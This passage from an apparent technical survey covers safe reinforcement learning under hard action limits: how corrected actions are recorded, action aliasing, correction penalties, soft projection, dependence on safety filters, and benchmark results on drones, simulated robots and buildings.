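On-policy methods such as PPO learn only from actions that the current policy has just chosen, so the proposed action is the better one to store. Their gradient depends on the stored action's probability under the policy, which may be extremely low for a corrected action. Suppose a Gaussian policy has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the software reduces its proposals to 1. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, where $a$ is the stored action. Its magnitude is 3.3 for a proposal one standard deviation from the mean and 22 for the executed action. If executed actions are stored, a few corrected steps could therefore dominate the update.

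Off-policy methods such as DQN, TD3 and SAC can learn from actions that another controller chose, so it is better to train them on the executed action than on the one the policy proposed. This credits the reward to the action that produced it.

Krasowski and colleagues tested these ways of recording corrected actions on their simulated quadrotor with TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, using ten random seeds per algorithm. On average, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections, whether the software projected or replaced forbidden actions. A constant penalty was enough. Storing the executed action helped when the software used projection but did harm when it used replacement, especially for PPO. They suggest this is because replacement changes actions more, which makes the executed action less likely under the policy. They recommend using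 a penalty where possible and storing executed actions only with off-policy methods.

### Projection inside the environment or inside the policy

For projection, the choice of record goes together with a choice of gradient. Let $P_s(a)$ be the permitted action nearest to $a$ in state $s$. If the projection is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of each proposal, $\tilde Q(s,a)=Q(s,P_s(a))$. A deterministic policy then follows the usual gradient:

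$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a\tilde Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\big].$$

If the projection is the policy's last layer, the critic learns the value of executed actions, and the gradient passes back through the projection:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\;D_s\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=P_s(\mu_\theta(s))}\big].$$

The matrix $D_s$ is the projection's Jacobian, which gives the change in the executed action for a small change in the proposed action. The critic's learning target must also project the next action.

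The chain rule gives $\nabla_a\tilde Q=D_s\nabla_aQ$, so the two gradients are equal if both critics are exact. They differ in practice because the environment-side critic only estimates the effect of the projection.

Some earlier work mixed the two arrangements, training the critic on executed actions but updating the actor as if there were no projection. The update uses the critic's slope at 27 metres per second, a speed missing from the critic's training data for driving behind the lorry. Kasaura and colleagues compared this with training the critic on proposed actions, both with TD3. On the two-joint arm with the limit $a_1^2+a_2^2\le0.05$, the mixed version scored −4.7 and the version trained on proposed actions scored 17.8. On a walking robot with a power limit, the scores were 1,479 and 4,460. In one HalfCheetah task, however, they were almost the same (9,668 and 9,780).

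These results seem to conflict with the finding that storing executed actions helps when the limit is enforced by projection. The distance between proposals and permitted actions may explain the difference. The arm's limit permits very few actions, so proposals can end up far from any action in the critic's data. With a looser limit, the critic extrapolates only a short way. In either case, as with rescaling, storing executed actions is consistent only if the actor's update also includes the projection.

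### Action aliasing

Suppose an action has two components and the only limit is $a_1\le1$. The proposals (3, 0.2) and (2, 0.2) both become (1, 0.2), so they lead to the same reward and the same next state. This is called action aliasing, and it leaves the learner with no evidence that 2 is closer to a permitted action than 3.

The effect on the gradient is easy to calculate. Let the true value of an action be

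$$Q(a)=-2a_1^2-(a_2-0.7)^2,$$

which is highest at (0, 0.7). At the executed action (1, 0.2), the critic's gradient is (−4, 1), so lowering $a_1$ would improve the result a lot. But changing $a_1$ from 3 to 2.9 doesn't change the executed action, whereas a change in $a_2$ passes through unaltered. The Jacobian and the signal that reaches the policy are therefore

$$D_s=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad D_s\begin{pmatrix}-4\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

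Repeated updates raise $a_2$ to 0.7 and leave $a_1$ at 3. The software keeps executing (1, 0.7), which has a value of −2, although the permitted action (0, 0.7) has a value of 0. Updates for other states may shift $a_1$, because all states share the network's parameters, but updates for this state do not move it back inside the limit.

This is the zero-gradient problem, and it is worse at a corner. With a second limit $a_2\le1$, the proposal (3, 2) becomes (1, 1) and every entry of the Jacobian is zero, so the policy receives no gradient signal.

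The aliasing remains when the projection is placed in the environment. An exact critic would give all proposals with $a_1\ge1$ and the same $a_2$ the same value, so its slope in the direction of $a_1$ would be zero there too. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. In practice, the critic is a neural network fitted to samples, so its estimate may still slope slightly beyond the limit. This error can help by pointing the policy back toward permitted actions. The Jacobian in the policy-side formula is exact, so the gradient in the direction of $a_1$ is always lost there.

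If the best action lies beyond the limit, losing the signal does less harm, because the projection already sets that component to its best permitted value. The exception is a corner of the permitted set, where the policy may need to move along one of the edges. In a navigation example from Markgraf and colleagues, a policy with the projection as its last layer got stuck at such a corner.

Random exploration can also supply the missing information. A Gaussian policy with a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 proposes an $a_1$ below 1 in 16% of steps. Those steps earn more, so the stochastic gradient lowers the mean. With a mean of 2, the policy proposes an $a_1$ below 1 only about once in 2,300 steps.

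### What theory says about the two placements

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the projection is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. The proposal, the projection and the environment's response happen in the same order either way. Projection leaves permitted actions unchanged, so a policy that proposes actions to an environment with the projection built in can reproduce any safe policy. The proof does not show whether training finds the best policy.

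For some algorithms, the placement makes no difference to training either. One of these is A2C (advantage actor-critic), an on-policy method related to PPO. It learns a value for each state rather than for each action, and judges an action by

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\big(r_{t+l}+\gamma V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\big),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much weight later steps receive. This estimate contains only rewards and states, which are the same whichever action the learner stores. The other factor in the gradient is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$. Projection piles up probability on the edge of the permitted set, and there is generally no formula for the resulting distribution. But an earlier proof by Gros and colleagues shows that the log-probability of the proposed action gives the correct gradient on average. Both placements can therefore use the same expression,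 and if they start from the same parameters, every update is identical.

The result covers algorithms that follow the policy gradient directly. Markgraf and colleagues did not extend the analysis to PPO or SAC, which modify that gradient.

### Correction penalties and the goal they create

The most common remedy for aliasing is to deduct an amount that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r'=r-w\,\lVert a-P_s(a)\rVert^2.$$

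With $w=0.5$, the penalty is 2 for the proposal (3, 0.2) and 0.5 for (2, 0.2), so the two proposals now give different learning signals. At (3, 0.2), the penalty for this step adds −2 to the gradient for $a_1$, which moves the proposal back toward the limit. The critic's estimate also includes the penalties for later corrections, which can favour actions well inside the permitted set.

A penalty in the reward works when the projection is part of the environment. If the projection is part of the policy, the penalty can't restore the gradient signal, because the critic's gradient still passes through the projection's Jacobian. Some methods therefore subtract the squared distance $w\lVert\mu(s)-P_s(\mu(s))\rVert^2$ directly from the policy's objective. This distance loss pushes $a_1$ down with a strength of 2 at $a_1=3$, 0.5 at $a_1=1.5$ and zero at $a_1=1$. It can bring a proposed action to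 the edge of the permitted set but no further, and it ignores corrections that the action may cause later.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic for the policy side. This second critic estimates the discounted sum of present and future penalties for a proposed action. Its target is

$$y=w\,\lVert a-P_s(a)\rVert^2+\gamma\,Q_{\text{pen}}(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the next proposal. The policy then follows the policy-side gradient minus $\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_aQ_{\text{pen}}(s,a)$. This extra term does not pass through the projection, so the Jacobian can't erase it.

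In principle, a correction penalty need not reduce the best return. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) argues that an optimal policy never proposes an action that needs correcting, since it could propose the permitted action directly and avoid the penalty. This argument assumes that the policy can choose its actions precisely.

Penalizing corrections makes a policy with random exploration keep a margin from the limit, which lowers the reward whenever the best action is at the limit. For example, suppose the reward equals the executed $a_1$, the limit is 1, and the proposals are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. Without a penalty, the policy can set its mean proposal to 1.4, and the executed action averages 0.998. With a penalty weight of $w=10$, the best mean proposal is 0.89, and the executed action averages 0.85.

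A large penalty can also dominate training. In the pendulum task that Markgraf and colleagues tested with TD3, an environment-side penalty with $w=2$ eliminated corrections but lowered the average return from −11.5 to −45.5. In a building task, $w=1$ cut the average number of corrections from 17 to 0 and lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1.

### How the remedies performed

Markgraf and colleagues compared the placements on four simulated tasks. The first two were stabilising a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, where safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide. In the third, a point-shaped robot had to find a short path past three obstacles, so the best actions were close to the limit. The fourth was running a building's battery and heat pump at low cost while keeping the indoor temperature near a target.

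They trained each method seven times, evaluated every policy on ten random seeds, and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the average returns with TD3, using the best weight for each modified method.

| Method | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Obstacles | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment side | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Environment side with penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
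| Policy side | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Policy side with distance loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Policy side with penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy side did clearly worse in three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. This agrees with the theory that a learned critic can lessen the effects of aliasing but an exact Jacobian cannot. Both remedies helped the policy side in every task. The penalty critic had the higher average in three tasks, while the distance loss did better in the obstacle task, where stopping at the edge of the permitted set is often the right action.

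The remedies look somewhat better in the table than they would in use, because the table shows results for only the best of four weights. The results also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 in the obstacle task. In statistical tests, at least one improved policy-side method matched or beat the environment-side method with a penalty in every task. But training on the policy side took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long, because every update must differentiate through the projection.

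With A2C, the two placements gave identical results, as the proof implies. But aliasing still sometimes affected stochastic policies. On the pendulum, A2C without a remedy had a return of −177 and needed about 170 corrections per test run. The best penalty raised the return to −25, and a distance loss on the policy's mean raised it to −7. On the quadrotor, the best penalty raised the return from −66 to −50.

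In the obstacle task, every remedy made A2C perform worse, some slightly and others substantially. With a correction penalty of weight 1, the return fell from −19 to −50 and the average number of corrections rose from 57 to 100, so penalizing corrections doesn't always reduce them.

### Frank–Wolfe policy optimisation

*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) proposes to avoid the Jacobian by separating the policy's update from the enforcement of the limits. The method uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard way to optimise a function over a convex set, to find a permitted reference action that should improve on the current one. It then trains the network to output that reference action.

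As Kasaura and colleagues write it, the method evaluates the critic's gradient at the executed action and finds the permitted action $c$ that lies furthest in that direction:

$$c=\arg\max_{x\in A(s)}\;x\cdot\nabla_aQ(s,a)\big|_{a=P_s(\mu(s))}.$$

The reference action takes a small step of size $\eta$ towards it:

$$a_{\text{ref}}=P_s\big(\mu(s)+\eta\,[\,c-P_s(\mu(s))\,]\big).$$

This requires a bounded set, so let both components in the earlier example run from −1 to 1. The proposal is again (3, 0.2), the executed action (1, 0.2) and the critic's gradient (−4, 1). The furthest permitted action in the gradient's direction is (−1, 1). With $\eta=0.05$, the step leads to (2.9, 0.24), which is projected to give the reference (1, 0.24). Training the network towards this reference lowers $a_1$ from 3 to 1. The next reference is (0.9, 0.28), which is inside the limit, so the proposal can continue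 towards better actions. With ordinary policy-side projection, $a_1$ would still be 3.

The drawback is that each update requires solving optimisation problems for every state in the batch. In tests by Kasaura and colleagues, the method did best among the TD3 variants on the two-joint arm but had no clear advantage elsewhere. On HalfCheetah with a power limit, it scored 6,213, while TD3 with a critic trained on proposed actions scored 8,255 without a penalty and 8,475 with one. The second method is much simpler and needs no projection during updates, though it can also suffer from aliasing.

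### Softening the projection during training

A different approach keeps the exact projection for executed actions and uses a softer one for learning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, developed this for robots that carry a load together with people. A barrier function supplies the limits, and a quadratic program enforces them on the joint action of all the robots. During training, a second map moves each proposal $a$ towards the permitted set without forcing it all the way:

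$$\bar a=\arg\min_x\;\tfrac12\lVert x-a\rVert^2+\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\sum_j v_j(x)^2,$$

where $v_j(x)$ is the amount by which $x$ breaks limit $j$. For the limit $a_1\le1$ and $\kappa=4$, the proposal (3, 0.2) becomes (1.4, 0.2). The Jacobian's first entry is now $1/(1+\kappa)=0.2$ instead of zero, so a signal of (−4, 1) reaches the policy as (−0.8, 1), and $a_1$ can move back inside.

The software adds exploration noise to the softened action, then projects the result exactly before executing it. During training, $\kappa$ increases so that the softened actions break the limits less and less, but this also weakens the signal. At $\kappa=99$, the softened $a_1$ is 1.02 and only 1% of the signal remains.

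Li and colleagues tested the method in nine simulated scenarios, in which three robots carried a shared load through gates, corridors and a maze. Without a filter, the robots succeeded in 67.3% of attempts and had 127.5 collision steps per 1,000. Adding the exact filter reduced collision steps to 1.9 but lowered success to 59.3%. Also training with the soft projection raised success to 67.7%, with 1.4 collision steps. The full SAGE method, which also coordinates the updates of the separate policies, achieved 71.0% success with 0.5 collision steps. Some collisions remained because the limits rely on a one-step prediction of the robots' motion.

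These results show that changing only the training can recover the performance lost to a filter. They are weaker evidence about the zero-gradient problem, because the filtered policy used for comparison seems to have been trained with the projection as part of the environment. If so, its gradient did not contain the exact Jacobian that the soft version replaces.

### Training a quadrotor behind a filter

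Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight, with a predictive safety filter that corrected its actions. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so the drone had to cut the outermost parts. The researchers modified training by filtering every action, deducting from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared correction, and starting episodes only from states where the filter could find a safe plan. They stored the policy's proposed actions, as PPO requires.

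The table compares this with ordinary training. Each row averages five training runs, tested from 100 starting points. A perfect return would be 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
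| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

In tests with the filter on, the best policy trained with the filter scored 7% higher than the policy from ordinary training, but only 2% higher than the best one trained with a penalty for violations. It also flew more smoothly than the policy trained without a penalty, whose rotor commands changed rapidly because the filter kept correcting actions that exceeded the limits.

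The larger benefit was faster learning. With all three changes, training passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training, although each step took about five times as long to compute. Part of the gain came from the safe starting states, which improved learning even without the filter. Only the filtered learners in the table had these starting states, which weakens the comparison.

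The small share of violations in training arose because the researchers had softened the filter's limits so that it always had a solution. No violations occurred in the final simulated tests with the filter.

The researchers then flew the policies on a real Crazyflie, a small research drone, with the filter on. Training behind the filter with a correction penalty of 1 gave an average return of 316, compared with 264 for ordinary training and 312 for training with a violation penalty of 1. A simple penalty therefore seems to give most of the improvement. For these flights, the filter allowed for a model error of up to 0.05, but the largest measured error was 0.13, so its safety guarantee did not strictly hold.

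Oh and colleagues also found that SAC trained with either of their filters matched or exceeded the return of unfiltered SAC on a simulated car.

### Removing the filter

Aliasing also explains why a policy can come to depend on its filter. If the filter always changes a proposed 3 to 1, training does not teach the policy to stop proposing 3. Without the filter, the system executes 3.

In the quadrotor experiments, removing the filter cut the return from 212.6 to 11.2 when the correction penalty was 0.1. With a penalty of 10, the average return stayed at 210.7, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50, so some flights without the filter probably went badly. With a penalty of 100, removing the filter also did not change the average much, but the return with the filter on was lower than at the smaller penalties.

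A policy can reach a stable return and still fly unsafely. Without the filter, every policy violated the limits, even those trained with the largest penalties, though larger penalties reduced the number of violations.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied dependence on the filter at a larger scale in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents with PPO and SAC, using four kinds of filter and several kinds of training record, and tested each agent with and without its filter. They concluded that an agent trained with a filter always risks becoming dependent on it.

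Li and colleagues instead measured how often the policy's raw proposals broke the limits while the filter was still on. Under deployment conditions, soft projection lowered this rate from 29% to 21% and the average size of the correction from 0.21 to 0.13, so the policy had learned only part of the constraints.

Even a very low intervention rate would not show that a policy is safe without the filter. The filter has kept the system out of dangerous states throughout training, so the policy has little or no experience of them. One uncorrected mistake could take the system into such a state, where the policy's next proposed actions may be worse. If the filter's software can fail in use, the system therefore needs a separate fallback controller that can bring it to safety without the policy.

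## What comparisons show about safety, learning and cost

Most papers on hard action limits test one new method against an unrestricted policy or one trained with a penalty. These tests can show that a method works, but they do little to help a designer choose between masking, projection and replacement. Two benchmarks from 2023 compare many methods on the same tasks. Differences in tasks and permitted sets explain much of the apparent conflict between their rankings and later results.

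### Holding a pendulum and a drone steady

The 2023 version of the survey by Krasowski and colleagues compares random replacement, a fallback controller, projection and masking. The two tasks were to hold a pendulum upright and to hold a drone at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it around in a vertical plane. Within each task, all the methods used the same control invariant set, so none benefited from a better model. The researchers trained TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions, using ten random seeds for each configuration.

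The enforced policies never violated the limits, while the unenforced ones did so during training, even after converging. In tests of the trained drone policies, TD3, SAC and continuous PPO without enforcement had violation rates of 94 to 96%. Discrete PPO without enforcement had no violations and scored as well as the best enforced version of the same algorithm.

The table gives the average reward in the drone tests, with the intervention rate in brackets. Rewards closer to zero are better. The policies learned from their proposed actions, without a correction penalty.

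| Algorithm | Random replacement | Fallback controller | Projection | No enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.86 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.11 |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.90 |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.88 |

Random replacement had the best average score over the five algorithms, but the fallback controller and projection both beat it with continuous PPO. Masking had the worst score of any enforced method with continuous PPO (−0.43) but the best score with TD3 (−0.16). The methods differed little on the pendulum, where nearly all scored between −0.06 and −0.15. The exceptions were PPO policies that learned from executed actions after projection, which scored −1.14 and −0.52.

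Projection intervened more often than random replacement with all four algorithms in the table. One likely reason is that it tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe set. The learner's incentives probably matter too. Projection replaces a forbidden action with one close to it, while random replacement substitutes an arbitrary action, which is usually bad for a drone that has to hover. Random replacement therefore discourages the policy from proposing forbidden actions, even without a penalty.

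Adding a correction penalty helped most where interventions were frequent. With discrete PPO and projection, it cut the intervention rate from 46% to 2% and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.24, but with SAC it made almost no difference.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement as the easiest method to implement for continuous actions. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller, partly because small numerical errors left their optimisation problem without a solution, so they needed a backup. In late 2025, Jin and colleagues still cited replacement as the best performer. But which replacement action works best is less settled. In a 2023 study of energy management by Ceusters and colleagues, which the survey describes, a fallback controller performed better than random replacement.

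Both benchmark tasks reward the policy for staying near a point well inside the safe set, so a cautious policy loses little reward. Krasowski and colleagues argue that the results are likely to transfer to real systems, because engineers often reduce such systems to small models with a disturbance term. This argument is good for the safety check but weaker for the ranking, which also depends on how hard the task is to learn. They themselves call for tests on more complex tasks.

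### Thirteen algorithms on simulated robots

Kasaura and colleagues compared nine variants of TD3 and four of SAC on a two-joint arm and three running or hopping robots. They tested these robots under limits on torque and power, some of which changed with joint angles or speeds. Each variant trained with ten random seeds, for 300,000 steps on the arm and a million on the other robots. The sets of permitted actions were convex and had exact formulas, so the benchmark tests how well a policy learns under a given limit but not how a designer should find that limit.

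The simplest variants leave the learning algorithm unchanged, training on proposed actions and letting the environment project them onto the allowed set. The table compares these variants, with a penalty added, to more specialised ones. The arm's torque limit is an ellipse that changes with the angle of its second joint. HalfCheetah has a power limit, and the other two robots have both a power limit and a torque limit.

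| Method | Arm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, proposed actions and penalty | 18.5 | 8,475 | 3,261 | 4,102 |
| TD3, Frank–Wolfe | 18.0 | 6,213 | 1,785 | 3,408 |
| TD3, alpha-projection | 18.3 | 9,165 | 3,260 | 3,377 |
| TD3, radial squashing | 17.8 | 8,736 | 3,251 | 3,467 |
| SAC, proposed actions and penalty | 18.5 | 9,973 | 2,992 | 4,127 |
| SAC, alpha-projection | 14.9 | 9,646 | 2,867 | 4,105 |
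| SAC, radial squashing | −2.3 | 7,904 | 3,300 | 3,961 |

No specialised method consistently beats the simple one, SAC trained on proposed actions, which Kasaura and colleagues recommend as a first choice, with or without a penalty. Radial squashing with SAC had the highest return on Hopper but failed on the arm, and they leave explaining why to future work.

Projection layers inside the network were so slow that the researchers could not run them on the larger robots with the usual batches of 100 or more states. They therefore repeated three tasks with batches of 16. On HalfCheetah, TD3 with a projection layer and a penalty scored 7,306, compared with 6,787 for the simple method with a penalty. On Walker2d, the projection layer scored lower, with 3,292 compared with 3,767. Both differences are about as large as the statistical uncertainty or smaller. With its normal batch size, the simple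 method reached 8,475 on HalfCheetah, so the slow layer also lowers return if it requires smaller batches.

This conclusion applies only to TD3, because a projection layer leaves SAC without a usable probability density. Markgraf and colleagues found in 2025 that projection inside the policy can match or beat the simple arrangement when it includes a remedy for action aliasing, though training again took much longer.

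The simple method is a weaker choice outside robotics. Hung and colleagues found that it performed poorly at allocating network traffic and shared bicycles. In the traffic task, only 4% of the trained policy's proposals were permitted with SAC, and hardly any were with DDPG, TD3's predecessor. The solver then determines almost every allocation by finding the nearest permitted one, which may not be a good one.

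### Why continuous masks won elsewhere

In 2024, Stolz and colleagues found that continuous masks beat random replacement by a wide margin on a simulated walker, but replacement did better in the drone benchmark. The shape of the masks explains part of the difference. The mask of Krasowski and colleagues can only be a box with the same centre as the full action range, so it excludes many permitted actions when the permitted set is lopsided. This happens near the edge of the safe set, where a strong push back matters most. The later masks of Stolz and colleagues fit more general shapes.

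The size of the permitted set also matters. On the walker, about 8% of actions were permitted, so random replacement would initially override more than 90% of an untrained policy's choices, and it would learn mostly from the results of random actions. In the drone benchmark, the trained policies that had learned from their proposed actions needed random replacement in at most 23% of steps.

The two studies hardly disagree on drones. Stolz and colleagues also found that random replacement performed about as well as their masks in both of their quadrotor tasks. The masks had a clear advantage only in navigation and walking, which the drone benchmark did not include.

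The studies were run differently, so any finer ranking is doubtful. Stolz and colleagues used only PPO and tuned each enforcement method separately. Krasowski and colleagues averaged over five algorithms and list one group of settings for each algorithm and task, which may suit some enforcement methods better than others. A designer could reasonably start with replacement for a hovering drone, and with a mask when the permitted actions form a narrow set in many dimensions. However, no study has varied the set's size and shape while keeping everything else the same.

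### Violations in training and in use

The evidence is strongest on whether enforcement prevents violations. When the permitted sets came from a correct model or an exact formula, enforced policies had no violations in any of these comparisons, regardless of which learning algorithm proposed the actions. Since the proof already rules out violations in these cases, the result is partly a test of whether the software implements the method correctly.

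When the sets of permitted actions are learned from data, the results vary much more. Brahmanage and colleagues ran five methods on the four ball and spaceship tasks that Dalal and colleagues introduced in 2018. All five projected forbidden actions onto limits from a learned linear model. No violations occurred in the simplest ball task. Depending on the method, the violation rate during training ranged from 12% to 90% in the spaceship corridor and from 11% to 92% in the spaceship arena.

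Dalal and colleagues had no violations in the same tasks with a similar model. They set their limits slightly inside the true walls, a margin that the formula in the later study lacks. The learning algorithms also differed, so the margin may not fully explain the difference in violations. Still, the results suggest that projecting onto a learned limit without a margin is not safe enough for a real machine.

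Prediction errors also left some collisions in Li and colleagues' load-carrying simulations. Across nine scenarios, between 0.2 and 10.3 of every 1,000 steps involved a collision when the exact filter was used on its own. The highest rate was in an L-shaped corridor, where it was 85.2 without a filter.

### Learning speed and final return

Policies with enforced limits usually perform better at the start of training because the limits exclude the worst actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that they also converged about as fast as policies without enforced limits, or faster. In other results, the speed-up ranges from fourfold, in De Cooman and colleagues' motorway task, to none, in their pendulum task. The speed-up is probably largest where an unrestricted learner would spend most of its time crashing.

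Limits can also slow learning. Krasowski and colleagues note that an unrestricted policy may learn more about a system's dynamics by trying unsafe actions. *CBF-RL* (2025), which describes a method for training humanoid robots, warns that restricting exploration too much can keep a complex robot from finding new or efficient ways to move.

Whether a filter speeds up learning also depends on whether one counts steps or computing time. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' filtered quadrotor learned in fewer steps than with ordinary training, but training took roughly twice as much computing time because each step took much longer to compute. The trade-off is worthwhile on a real drone, where every step wears the machine and risks a crash, but not in a fast simulator.

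The effect on final return is mixed. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, adding the exact filter lowered the success rate in eight of nine cases. The largest drop was at a very narrow gate, from 68.7% to 48.1%. In the L-shaped corridor, the success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.3%.

A limit can also raise the return. On the two-joint arm, Kasaura and colleagues' best average return was 18.6 with no additional limit, but two of their methods reached 19.7 with a tight limit on total torque. A limit can't improve the best possible policy, so this one must have made a good policy easier to find.

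Hung and colleagues compared their rejection-based method with FOCOPS, an algorithm for constraints on average cost, to which they added projection. Their method had the higher return in all eight tasks, for example 8,380 against 6,080 on HalfCheetah. On the four-legged Ant, only 26% of the actions FOCOPS proposed were permitted, compared with almost 100% for their method. This suggests that algorithms designed to limit average cost are poorly suited to limits on every action, though the comparison covers only one such algorithm.

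### Steadiness across seeds

Averages can hide failed training runs. In tests by Kasaura and colleagues on Hopper with two limits, SAC trained on proposed actions scored an average of 3,257, with a standard error of 19. With a penalty for violations, the average fell to 2,992 and the standard error rose to 300. Over ten runs, these errors correspond to standard deviations of about 60 and 950, so the penalty probably ruined a few runs and left the others almost unchanged. On most of the other tasks, adding the penalty to SAC did not change the spread much.

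Reporting only the best policy from each run also makes training look steadier than it was. Policies were tested every 5,000 steps, and the reported returns come from the best version in each run, so a policy that learned well and later deteriorated would still get a good score. This is reasonable if the designer can also test and store policies during training, but the scores are little help in predicting how a robot would perform if it kept learning while in use.

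A policy can earn steady returns without following the limits by itself. On HalfCheetah, the rejection-based policies of Hung and colleagues proposed permitted actions 78% of the time, with a spread of 29 percentage points across five seeds. The Frank–Wolfe method reached 97%, with a spread of 1 point. Both methods execute only permitted actions, but the rejection-based one relies on its enforcement software much more in some runs than in others.

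### Stability of the controlled system

There is much less evidence on whether a system under a bounded policy returns to rest after a disturbance. The benchmarks measure cumulative reward, violations and computing time, but not how long a system takes to settle or how much it oscillates. Staying inside a control invariant set does not guarantee that a system comes to rest, because a drone can circle its target forever without leaving the set.

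The printed formula for the drone task gives a reward at each step of about $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the drone's state and the target state. The reported values are negative, so they seem to be this quantity minus 1. If so, the −0.16 for TD3 with a mask corresponds to a distance of about 0.17, and the −0.43 for continuous PPO with the same mask to about 0.56, in mixed units of position, angle and speed. TD3 therefore kept the drone much closer to its target, but the average reward doesn't show whether a drone hovered slightly off target or swung back and forth across it.

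*Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests the stronger requirement of reaching a target safely and remaining safe afterwards. A four-legged robot had to jump a 25-centimetre gap while a filter corrected a policy that only walked towards the far side. The safety measure combined the body's height above the ground, its tilt, and contact by parts other than the feet.

Over 1,000 simulated attempts per filter, a filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. A second filter, which also required the robot to reach the far side, often got it across, but the robot could still fall when it landed. A third, which also required the robot to stay safe after landing, had a significantly higher success rate than both. This is evidence that the specification determines what kind of stability a filter provides, although staying upright is a weaker property than converging to a resting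 point.

### Computing time per decision

In the small robot tasks, enforcement is fast enough for almost any controller. Hung and colleagues timed a million evaluation steps on four tasks. Their rejection-based method took 45 to 64 seconds. The slowest method, SAC with projection on the two-joint arm, took 303 seconds, or about 0.3 milliseconds per step, while a robot that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 milliseconds for each.

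Differences in running time matter more in training, which can require a projection for every state in every batch. Kasaura and colleagues timed the first 1,000 updates on HalfCheetah and found that projection layers and the Frank–Wolfe method were the slow options. Alpha-projection and radial squashing with SAC took 2.4 to 2.5 times as long as the simple method. The solver is an even larger bottleneck when the permitted set is not convex. The learned flow of Brahmanage and colleagues largely avoids this bottleneck.

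These times exclude the work of finding the permitted set, which the benchmarks supply as a formula. For a real system, this can be the largest part of the work, and it depends on how much of the set the method needs. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the time needed to compute a mask grows with the length of the action list, while the time needed for a fallback controller can stay constant. If a check takes 1 millisecond and the list has 1,000 actions, computing the mask takes a second, while checking a single proposal and keeping a fallback ready takes about a millisecond.

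### Robots and vehicles outside the simulator

Physical tests are still rare. Krasowski and colleagues reviewed 47 works on provably safe reinforcement learning up to 2023 and marked only six as including physical experiments, two each with aerial vehicles, ground vehicles and robot arms. The works on power systems all used simulators.

One of the ground-vehicle tests, by Kochdumper and colleagues (2023), used F1TENTH, a model racing car about a tenth of normal size. Their method uses set-based reachability analysis to find the permitted actions and projects forbidden proposals onto them. It covers nonlinear systems with disturbances of limited size, so it doesn't need a linear approximation of the car's dynamics. The drawback is that it must solve a hard optimisation problem with both whole-number and continuous variables and polynomial constraints. The test showed that such a method can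 run on a physical car, but driving a model car is much less demanding than driving in road traffic.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 involve more complicated robots. The four-legged robot in *Winning a Won Game* also jumped the gap in a hardware test, landed safely and stayed upright. Its filter used 36 state variables and corrected 12 joint targets, far more than for the drones in the benchmarks. *CBF-RL* combines a filter based on barrier functions with rewards for safe behaviour to train a humanoid robot to climb stairs.

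Li and colleagues had two humanoid robots carry a load with a person. Their quadratic program treated the person's measured movement as fixed and adjusted only the robots' actions. Li and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the system is feasible to deploy. Their success and collision rates come from simulations, so they don't measure how well the system works beside people.

None of these demonstrations can establish a low failure rate. Even 100 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence, and a robot that works beside people must fail far less often.

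### Buildings in operation

Learned policies are easier to test for months in buildings, because buildings change slowly and a conventional controller can usually take over. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live tests from 2022 on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. Each test lasted about three months, in spring or autumn conditions. The policy chose twelve setpoints, including temperatures, and which equipment to turn on or off. The existing controllers carried out these choices.

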